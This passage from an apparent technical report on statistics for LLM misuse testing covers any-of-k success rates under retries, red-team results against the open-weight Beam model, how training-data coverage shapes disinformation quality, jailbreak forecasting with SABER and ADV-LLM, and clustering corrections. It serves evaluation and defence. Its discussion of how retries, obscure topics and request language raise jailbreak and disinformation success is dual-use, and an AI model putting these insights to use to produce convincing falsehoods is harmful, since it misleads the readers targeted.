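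A more important exception is a user who learns from failures. If the model refuses a request or gives a poor answer, the user can reword the prompt, so p changes from try to try. The any-of-k rate is then one minus the product of the k failure probabilities. Suppose p starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points with each revision, reaching 20% on the tenth try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 69%, compared with 18% if p had stayed at 2%. A tester who keeps sending the same prompt will underestimate what this user can do.

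*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight models with public weights and found that attacks spread over several conversation turns succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as single requests. Attackers may have learned from their failures, but longer conversations also give them more chances to succeed, and the model's earlier answers can influence later ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from learning.

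Failed tries can also have a cost, because each call to a monitored service gives the provider another opportunity to notice the user. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build this into a cost-discounted success rate. An attack that fails scores zero, and one that succeeds scores

1 − c × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first one, N is the maximum allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success halfway through the budget scores 0.95 and one at the very end still scores 0.8. The dataset's score is the average over all requests.

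They applied the measure to two attacks that search over many steps, GCG and PAIR, and to PAP, which uses a single persuasive rewording.

| Target model | GCG, plain → discounted | PAIR, plain → discounted | PAP, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

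Every discounted PAIR score is exactly 0.8 times the plain one, which is the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used its full budget of 20 iterations in their experiments, so the discount reflects how long they let the attack run, not how soon it could have succeeded. The value of c is also a choice that isn't based on a measured detection rate.

A direct estimate of the chance of detection would be more informative. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the provider blocks the user after each failed try with probability d. The chance of succeeding before a block is then p / (p + d − pd). If d is 2%, a user whose tries succeed half the time has a 98% chance of succeeding before a block, and one whose tries succeed 2% of the time has about a 50% chance. If the weights are published, the provider can't block anyone, so d is zero and any user with p above zero will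 eventually succeed.

### Attempts and broken scenarios in the Beam report

Beam's weights are public, so the number of tries matters a good deal in judging its safety tests. The startup Reflection AI introduced Beam on 5 October 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two success measures side by side, from tests that the company commissioned from the security firm Gray Swan.

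Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts on each scenario. An attempt is one user turn, and Shade can spread its turns over several conversations. Reflection reports two rates. The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response, which this report calls a mean rate. The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which this report calls an any-of-200 rate.

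For biological and chemical weapons, attempts rarely succeeded, and Shade found a working attack in fewer than half of the scenarios. Attempts also rarely succeeded for cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), but Shade found a working attack in most of those scenarios. Reflection cautions that the per-attempt rate measures how often an attempt succeeds, not whether a determined attacker can break the model.

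The two results are compatible. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would break a scenario 63% of the time. Shade's attempts are not independent, because it searches and deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so nobody can calculate one measure from the other. Those dead ends count as failures and lower the per-attempt rate, but the search may raise the break rate by finding approaches that repeated sampling would miss.

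A language model graded many of the attempts against a rubric. Its grading errors can build up over 200 attempts, so they could account for some of the breaks.

The influence-operations result also rests on only ten scenarios, all on controversial political or historical subjects. To pass, a text had to frame its subject manipulatively without obvious giveaways to a critical, informed reader. "Most" of ten could mean as few as six, and six out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. The result still gives good reason to think that a persistent user can get usable propaganda from Beam on some subjects. Estimating what a user could get in only ten attempts would require knowing which attempt first succeeded in each scenario.

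## Why success depends on how well the training data cover a topic

A success rate measured on one topic may poorly predict the rate on another. OpenAI attributed the differences it saw in GPT-2 to how familiar the model was with the subject. This familiarity amounts to topic coverage, which is how much text relevant to a topic the training data contain.

Suppose a user asks for a false report that Miley Cyrus has canceled a tour. The training data probably include thousands of articles that name her albums, relatives and past venues, and that show how entertainment reporters write. A model trained to predict those articles will tend to put the right names in the right places. If the user asks instead for a false report about a savings bank in a small town, the training data may include a dozen documents that mention the bank, or none. When the report needs the manager's name, the model produces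 one that would suit a bank manager anywhere. Models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones, according to *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about obscure subjects. The false report might therefore place the bank on a street in a larger town with a similar name.

Poor coverage affects the article's style less, because the model can learn style from reports about other banks. With a fluent model, the result is mostly wrong details in good prose, and only a reader who knows the subject will notice the errors.

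### Counting the relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured coverage by counting the training documents that name both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. Counting every document that mentions the subject is the simplest method, but it includes documents that name Dante without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that matches different names for the same person or place to a single database entry. Running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

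The number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer is only a rough measure of how many documents help answer it. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were false matches. Counting pairs still worked better than counting single names. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents naming only one of them did not correlate with the models' accuracy.

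Another method is to search the training data for exact strings. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer published all the training data. An exact search is fast and easy to repeat, but it misses alternative names and counts namesakes as the same person.

Both methods require the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish, so outsiders have to use a substitute. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's training set. They put the results in an appendix and warned that the counts might be inaccurate.

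An open collection of training text may be a reasonable substitute for a developer's own data when ranking topics by coverage. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five open collections and found similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But an open collection doesn't show what a developer licensed, filtered out or repeated many times. The comparison also left out questions with no matching documents, so it is least informative about the most obscure topics.

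A tester who wants to measure coverage for a misuse trial also has to decide which pairs of names to count. The event in a false report never happened, so no documents match it, and success depends on how well the training data cover the event's surroundings. For an event at a bank, the pairs would include the bank and its town, the bank and its manager, and the town and its streets.

### Coverage and correct answers

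Most of the evidence on coverage comes from factual questions, which are easier to score than news articles. Kandpal and colleagues tested several families of models whose training data were public. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

People given the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not harder in themselves.

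Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They picked 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, but the second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

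This is good evidence that coverage matters, but it doesn't isolate the size of the effect. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues reported only the questions whose documents they had deleted, and a weaker model would do worse on those even if the documents had been kept. Testing other well-covered questions, with their documents left in place, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

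Kandpal and colleagues expected language models to struggle with obscure facts for a long time. They extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B had, to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Newer results suggest that this was too pessimistic, although they come from different questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which analyzed 4 million responses from 13 models, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but often failed to recall them when asked, especially the obscure ones.

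Retries are more useful when a model has learned a fact but recalls it unreliably. If the model gives the right name in 30% of its outputs, ten independent outputs will include it at least once 97% of the time, though the user still has to recognize which output is right. If the model never learned the name, only a lucky guess will produce it.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 recent models on 1,094 questions to which reputable sources give conflicting answers. For example, some sources say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say the 27th. The questions came from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52% of the time and failed outright 2% of the time. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters failed outright 42% to 81% of the time.

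A forger needs only one accepted answer, since a false article that gives either of the two birth dates won't look wrong. The best models did very well by that standard, and the small ones did badly. But Mother Teresa is well known, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers. The results are therefore little evidence of how well models would do on obscure people, such as a small-town bank manager.

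Coverage also affects longer texts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that in short biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller share of claims was accurate for rarely mentioned people than for famous ones. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

Events after the end of training are the extreme case, since the training data can't cover them at all. Ye and colleagues gave the largest OLMo 2 model multiple-choice questions, and it was right 80% to 83% of the time on material from its training data and about 44% of the time on later events. The real gap is probably smaller, because the questions about later events were filtered in a way that left the ones the models were worst at. To keep out questions that older knowledge could answer, Ye and colleagues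 dropped any that one of three OLMo 2 models had answered correctly even once in 11 tries.

### Removing a subject from the training data

If a model knows a subject because its training data cover it, a developer could reduce misuse by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

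The filter kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a technical list, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest version deleted all the rest, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that contained the terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

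O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models remained resistant to retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text.

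This is a cleaner test of coverage than deleting documents from C4, because the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one and the tests of unrelated knowledge served as a control. However, the models were small and had no training to follow instructions, and the questions were only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Nor does it seem to remove general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for behavior such as insulting people or trying to comply with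 a harmful request.

Most disinformation is hard to prevent by filtering training data. A false article about a politician uses the same names, places and style as true ones, so a filter would have to delete ordinary news to keep a model from learning them. Deleting articles that mention a known hoax would also delete the articles that debunk it, and a model that has never seen the hoax debunked may be more likely to support it.

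### Topics on which models resist

In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on 20 specific false or misleading narratives. These ranged from famous conspiracy theories to regional stories, such as a claim that Nigerians could print their own voter cards for the 2023 elections. Each model wrote six news articles on each narrative. Members of the research team rated the articles from seven of the models, or 42 articles per narrative.

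Coverage alone does not explain which narratives the models supported. They were more likely to argue against some of the most notorious ones, including the claims that vaccines cause autism and that COVID-19 patients were paid actors, and they supported the regional narratives more readily. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the knowledge to refute the regional narratives, because far less text discusses them.

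That explanation is plausible but untested, since Vykopal and colleagues didn't count documents. It also doesn't fit every narrative. The models readily supported the claim that ivermectin is an effective treatment for COVID-19, which was a well-known subject. The balance between text that spreads a claim and text that debunks it may matter more than the total amount of text about it.

In the same experiment, poor coverage made some articles worse. Models that had finished training before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine wrote implausible articles about the war until the researchers added a paragraph of background to the prompt.

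Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, kept the false claims the same and changed the country. They wrote 440 requests for articles based on real-world false claims, with blanks for the country or for a person, city or group from that country, and filled the blanks for 195 countries. Asked in English, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article 65.6% of the time for the United States and 82.0% of the time for Yemen. Across all countries, the model complied more often for those with lower scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Khan and colleagues used the index as a stand-in for how well the training data cover a country. It is a crude stand-in, because richer countries also differ in many other ways, including how well safety training is likely to have covered them.

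The language of the request also affected how often models complied. Llama 3.3 70B complied at least 97% of the time in Nepali, whichever region the claim concerned. Igbo has even less training text than Nepali, but GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be more likely to refuse when its knowledge is poor.

*Anecdoctoring* (2025) found that its attacks on GPT models succeeded about equally often in English, Spanish and Hindi, and for claims about the United States and India. Refusals varied by subject instead, and were especially common for public health. Because both countries are large and all three languages are widely spoken, their coverage in the training data may not differ enough to show an effect on success rates.

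Compliance is only half of what a misuse trial measures. The per-try success rate can be split into two parts:

p = (chance that the model complies) × (chance that the text convinces, given compliance)

Suppose half of the articles about the United States convince their readers, but only 40% of those about Yemen do. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance rates are 65.6% for the United States and 82% for Yemen, so p is about 33% for both countries (0.656 × 0.5 and 0.82 × 0.4). A tester who recorded only the final successes would wrongly conclude that the country made no difference, because the differences in compliance and persuasion cancel out.

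The first part also depends heavily on the model. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports that older Llama models and Gemma 2 27B refused to write disinformation most often, while several newer models tended to support a false narrative even when asked to argue against it. A ranking of topics from one model may therefore not hold for another, even one with nearly identical training data.

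### Readers who can't check the details

The second part depends on the reader as well as the text. Suppose an article contains ten checkable details. The model gets each one wrong with probability e, and the reader notices each wrong detail with probability r. If the details are independent, the chance that the reader notices nothing wrong is

(1 − e × r)¹⁰

The following values are invented, but they show how coverage and reader knowledge can pull in opposite directions.

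| Topic and reader | Chance a detail is wrong (e) | Chance the reader notices it (r) | Chance of noticing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous singer, ordinary reader | 5% | 50% | 78% |
| Small-town bank, outsider | 40% | 5% | 82% |
| Small-town bank, local resident | 40% | 50% | 11% |

In this example, the model makes eight times as many mistakes about the bank as about the singer. Yet the bank article does slightly better with outsiders than the singer article does with ordinary readers, though it nearly always fails with residents. A tester who recruits judges from the general public could therefore conclude that coverage has no effect, while one who recruits local judges would find a very large effect. The judges should resemble the intended audience, which may not be local. For example, a story meant to make people in another country despise the town can succeed even if no resident believes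 it.

The results from Vykopal and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues cannot show how large this effect is in practice. Vykopal's raters judged whether an article was coherent, looked like news and supported the narrative with plausible arguments, while Khan's labelers recorded only whether the model complied. A direct test would keep the false claim the same, vary how well the training data cover its setting, and show every article both to people who know the setting and to people who don't.

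Topics also differ in how many details they require. An angry rant can succeed with almost no facts, while a fake court report needs names, dates and procedure. By the formula, a text with two checkable details instead of ten would fool the local resident 64% of the time, even if the model knew no more about the town.

### Copied text

Good coverage can also raise the success rate by letting the model repeat text that a person wrote. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared text generated by GPT-2 and three smaller models with the training data. They used prompts from held-out documents. For their main results, they set top-k to 40, as OpenAI did for its published samples.

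Sequences of five or more words in the models' text usually appeared nowhere in the training data, and sequences of more than six words were new more often than in comparable human writing. But GPT-2 also produced several passages, each more than 1,000 words long, that matched training text word for word.

McCoy and colleagues think that models copy at length mainly when a passage appears many times in the training data. All three smaller models produced the same 100-word sequence about the Boat Race, an English rowing competition, and that sequence appeared 56 times in the Wikipedia articles they trained on. More cautious sampling settings also reduced the share of new text. These results are for GPT-2 and smaller models, so the rate of copying in current models could be quite different.

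A passage that a model copies from its training data is coherent because the original author wrote it that way. In a misuse trial, it could pass every judge and still be weak evidence that the model can write a new false story. It would also add little to release risk if anyone could find the original with a search engine. Text repeated often in the training data tends to be about well-covered subjects, so copying could make the model's advantage on those subjects look larger than it is.

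Testers can check for this by searching the training data for long sequences from the successful outputs. Outsiders without the data can search the web and open collections instead, although finding no match there doesn't prove that the text is new. Human writers also repeat titles, quotations and stock phrases, so the overlap means more when testers compare it with the overlap in human articles on the same subject.

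## Averaging over topics with different success rates

A developer who has tested many topics will usually want to summarize the results in one number. The simplest option is the pooled rate, the number of successes on all topics divided by the total number of tries. If every topic gets the same number of tries, the pooled rate fairly summarizes how often a single try succeeds, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of how often users succeed when they retry.

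Suppose a model writes a convincing false report about a famous singer in 50% of tries and one about a small-town bank in 2%. The pooled rate is 26%. Putting 26% into the any-of-k formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But that chance is actually 99.9% for the singer and 18% for the bank, so the true average is 59%.

The error arises because the chance that all k tries fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so a straight line joining any two points on its graph lies above the curve between them. The midpoint of the line between the singer and the bank is the average of their failure chances, 41%, but the curve at their average p of 26% is at 5%. The pooled rate therefore overstates the average any-of-k rate whenever p differs between topics and the user gets more than one try. It understates the average all-of-k rate, because p^k is also convex. For five successes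 in a row, the pooled rate gives 0.12%, while the true average is 1.6%.

The pooled rate gives the right answer if the topic is picked at random for each try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) work through this case in an appendix to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. A spammer who picks one of the two topics at random for each of ten messages has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, but a forger who needs the story about the bank has only an 18% chance in ten tries.

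To avoid the error, testers can estimate the any-of-k rate for each topic separately and then average the results. The formula that Chen and colleagues used for computer programs does this well, but it requires at least k outputs per topic. A tester with 100 outputs per topic who wants the rate for 1,000 tries might instead put each topic's observed success rate into the any-of-k formula. This goes wrong on hard topics. If a topic's p is 0.5%, 100 tries will produce no success 61% of the time. The tester will then predict that 1,000 tries would also all fail, when there is a 99% chance that at least one would succeed. Predicting results for more tries than were sampled requires an assumption about how many topics have success rates too low for the test to detect.

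### Describing the spread with a Beta distribution

A common assumption is that p varies between topics according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and the mean is α / (α + β). If α and β are both 1, every value of p is equally likely. If both are below 1, most topics have a p near 0 or near 1.

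To get the average chance that k tries all fail, multiply (1 − p)^k by the density and integrate over p. The density includes a constant, 1 / B(α, β), that makes its total equal 1. Multiplying by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

average failure = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. As k grows, the last ratio approaches k^(−α). (When α is 1, for example, it is exactly 1 / (β + k).) For large k, this gives

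any-of-k rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

Feng and colleagues write N where this formula has k.

The number α describes how concentrated the topics are near p = 0, and a small α means that many topics have very low success rates. After k tries, nearly all topics with p well above 1/k have had a success, so those still without one mostly have p below about 1/k. Under a Beta distribution, the share of topics below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the share still without a success after k tries shrinks as k^(−α). This decline is slower when α is small. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the share by 10^(−α), which is 10% when α is 1 and 56% when α is 0.25.

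The table shows any-of-k rates for three sets of topics that all have a pooled rate of 20%.

| Spread of p between topics | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: p is 20% on every topic | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| α = 1, β = 4 | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| α = 0.25, β = 1 | 50% | 71% | 84% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the same k^(−α) law a year before Feng and colleagues. They wanted to explain a puzzle in earlier results, including tests of Best-of-N on several companies' models. On each request, the chance of repeated failure fell exponentially with the number of tries k, as the single-topic formula predicts, but the average over requests fell much more slowly, as a power of k. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density of p near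 zero is itself a power of p. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data because Best-of-N eventually succeeded on every request to it, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall of the average.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues turned the law into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester draws n outputs for each request and counts the successes. For any α and β, the model gives the probability of each possible count, and a program searches for the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. Under this method, 0 successes in 100 tries is evidence that p is low but doesn't imply that it is zero.

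The version of SABER that usually did best starts from the measured any-of-n rate and uses only α to extend it:

predicted any-of-k rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n / k)^α

If 80% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.5, the share that has not yet succeeded falls from 20% to 6.3% at 1,000 tries, so the predicted success rate is 93.7%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They combined three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they drew 10,000 outputs per request to establish the true rates. They then predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 of those outputs per request, and repeated the prediction five times with different samples.

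SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points when each request's observed rate was put into the any-of-k formula. The 1.66 figure is in the paper's abstract and matches the mean of the twelve errors in its main results table. The introduction gives 1.25 for the same test, which none of the paper's tables supports, and the discussion of a chart gives 1.8.

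The average error makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because five of the twelve true rates were above 98% and left little room for error. On the other seven, SABER's mean error was 2.3 points and the simple method's was 17.2. SABER's worst miss was a prediction of 82.5% where the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test. The "true" rates are also only judges' verdicts. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the any-of-1,000 rate was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other, so the choice of judge mattered more than the forecasting error.

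The experiment also shows how a ranking based on single tries can mislead. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that get past refusals, beat random changes to letters and capitalization when each attack had one try against GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 tries, the random changes were ahead. These are the figures for the HarmBench judge:

| | ADV-LLM | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
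| Fitted β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Single-try rate implied by α and β | 27% | 15% |
| Measured any-of-1,000 rate | 75% | 93% |

ADV-LLM's α and β are both below 1, so it nearly always works on some requests and almost never on others. Its successes come early, after which each tenfold increase in tries still leaves 69% of its remaining failures in place, compared with 43% for the random changes.

Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows more slowly with additional tries when α is small. If 20% of requests remain after 100 tries, getting down to 5% takes 400 tries when α is 1 and 1,600 when α is 0.5. In one passage, they mistakenly write that risk grows rapidly when α is small.

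### Topics on which success is impossible

Under a Beta distribution no topic has a p of exactly zero, so the any-of-k rate approaches 100% as k grows. That is wrong if a filter blocks every output on some topics, or if the model lacks a fact it needs and can't guess. Feng and colleagues suggest assuming that success is impossible on a fraction π of topics. The rate then levels off at 1 − π, which is 90% if success is impossible on 10% of topics.

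A short test can't distinguish an impossible topic from a very hard one. If p is one in 10,000, 100 tries will almost always all fail, but 10,000 tries will produce at least one success 63% of the time. The two versions of the model can therefore fit the same data equally well but give different predictions for a user with the released weights and plenty of computing power. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, the plain Beta model implies that succeeding on 95% of requests would take tens of millions of tries, but if more than 5% of the requests are impossible, no number of tries will be enough.

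Feng and colleagues checked how well the Beta distribution fitted each of their twelve combinations. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the failures partly to an excess of requests with success rates near 0 or 1. A pass only means the test found no clear mismatch among 159 requests. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter for a good fit, because in most of their data no request had a single-try success rate above about 1% or 10%, whereas a standard Beta distribution extends to 100%.

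The fitted α and β also depend on which requests were sampled. A developer who fits them to requests about famous people and well-known events will learn little about the success rates of requests about small-town banks, however many outputs it draws.

Testers can also make predictions without choosing a distribution for p. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) estimate, for each prompt, a number of outputs that the model will probably produce before an unsafe one. They use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end before every patient has had the event of interest. Testing can likewise stop before a prompt has produced an unsafe output.

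### Why 1,000 outputs can carry the information of 64

Differences between topics also make a success rate less precise than one would expect from the number of outputs, a problem statisticians call clustering. Suppose a developer draws 50 outputs on each of 20 topics. If the first few outputs about the singer succeed, the next will probably succeed too, so it adds little information about how the model does on topics in general.

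They measure it with the intra-topic correlation, ρ. For yes-or-no results, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between topics:

ρ = variance of p between topics / [mean p × (1 − mean p)]

If half of the topics are like the singer (p = 50%) and half are like the bank (p = 2%), the variance of p is 0.24², or 0.0576. Dividing by 0.26 × 0.74 gives a ρ of 0.30. With m outputs per topic, the variance of the overall success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

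design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 outputs per topic and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7. Dividing the 1,000 outputs by 15.7 gives an effective sample size of about 64. If the observed rate is 26%, a developer who treats the outputs as 1,000 independent trials will report a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 29%. The correct interval is about 15% to 37%.

Drawing more outputs on the same topics hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of topics divided by ρ.

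| Topics | Outputs per topic | Total outputs | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A ρ of 0.3 is well within the range testers should expect. Under a Beta distribution, ρ equals 1 / (α + β + 1), so the α and β values Feng and colleagues fitted correspond to a ρ between 0.06 and 0.63. They tried each of 159 requests 100 times, for a total of 15,900 outputs. These would carry as much information as about 2,400 independent trials at the low end of that range and about 250 at the high end.

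Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general correction for groups of unequal size. For every pair of results in the same group, it adds a term that is positive when both results are above average or both are below. Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to three ordinary tests of language models. The corrected standard error (the typical error of the estimated score) was 3.05 times the uncorrected one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 and 1.10 times on the other two. Miller measured the threefold increase on different questions that shared a passage, although *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, cites it as an effect of sampling the same question repeatedly.

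When each question is sampled repeatedly, Miller recommends averaging the results for each question and treating those averages as the data. In the example above, the developer would have 20 numbers, one per topic, and would calculate the confidence interval from how much they vary. Miller also shows how quickly the benefit of repeated sampling shrinks. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one sample per question to four halves the variance of the overall score, but even unlimited samples can't cut it by more than two thirds.

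Estimating α requires more than one output per topic, since one output per topic gives no information about the spread of p. In simulations with 10,000 outputs to allocate, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten outputs on each of 1,000 requests. In their real data, with only 159 requests, the allocation mattered less. Using 50 outputs on every request gave an average error of 2.15 points, compared with 2.27 for 200 outputs on each of 40 requests.

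This analysis assumes that the developer wants to know about topics beyond the 20 it tested. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report that separates two measures of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* describes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the 20 topics alone, the correct interval in the example is about 24% to 28%, slightly narrower than the one for 1,000 independent trials. People who misuse a model choose their own topics, so the wider interval of 15% to 37% is usually the relevant one. Even that interval is valid only if the 20 topics are like a random draw from the topics that matter, but testers usually pick topics by hand.

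### Estimating every topic together

Developers often want a rate for each topic as well as an average, and they may have only a few outputs on some topics. Estimating each topic separately gives extreme rates, such as zero after five failures, while pooling all topics hides the differences between them. A hierarchical model estimates the topic rates and their spread together, and the spread determines how much the results on other topics count toward each topic's estimate.

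The Beta model already does this. Once α and β are known, the estimate for a topic is

estimated p = (α + successes) / (α + β + outputs)

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 1.6, so the average topic has a success rate of 20%. A topic with no success in five outputs gets an estimate of 5.7%, and one with no success in 50 gets 0.8%. This method, called partial pooling, gives the average less weight for topics with more outputs.

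If the tester puts the 5.7% into the any-of-k formula, the result overestimates the risk because of the same convexity problem. The formula gives a 44% chance of success in ten more tries, but the topic's true rate could be well above or below 5.7%, and averaging over the possible rates gives 32%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, extend the approach to more complicated tests. HiBayES is a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute. In its simplest form, the model for a misuse trial would be

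log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + topic effect

The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1, and the topic effects follow a bell curve whose width the program estimates from the data. Testers can add terms for the prompt, the language model or the broader subject area. The method is Bayesian, so testers state in advance what values they consider plausible, and the program updates those ranges using the results. The program returns a range for every topic's rate and for the spread between topics. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional methods unreliable. They acknowledge that it takes more work, because testers have to justify their starting assumptions and check that the calculation has settled on a stable answer.

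Statisticians disagree about whether the Bayesian approach is worth the extra work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional methods in its software but acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples.

The NIST report applied statistical models of the same family to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, they answered repeated questions more consistently, and their performance varied more from question to question. Retries would therefore probably help less on the table problems, where failures are concentrated on particular questions. Two sets of misuse topics with the same pooled success rate could differ in the same way, and the pooled rate alone would not show it.

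Partial pooling can understate the danger of the topics that matter most. If a model does unusually well on a dangerous topic but the tester has only three outputs on it, pooling will pull the estimate down towards the average. The tester can draw more outputs on that topic, or add a predictor of success, such as topic coverage, to the statistical model. With that predictor, each estimate moves towards the average for topics with similar coverage, so results for a small-town bank no longer lower the estimate for a famous singer.

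## Elicitation: how hard the testers tried

Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out what a model can produce, from rewording a prompt to retraining the model. Elicitation effort is how much of this they do, measured in tries, prompts, hours, computation and data. A 5% success rate after an afternoon of plain requests is very different from 5% after a month of retraining, because the first rate might rise a good deal with more work.

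### The methods and their costs

The table lists the main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it changes | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | Outputs per topic |
| Several wordings | The instructions | Wordings tried, hours spent writing them |
| Examples in the prompt | Style, length and format | Number and length of examples |
| Background documents | The facts the model can use | Words supplied, hours spent finding them |
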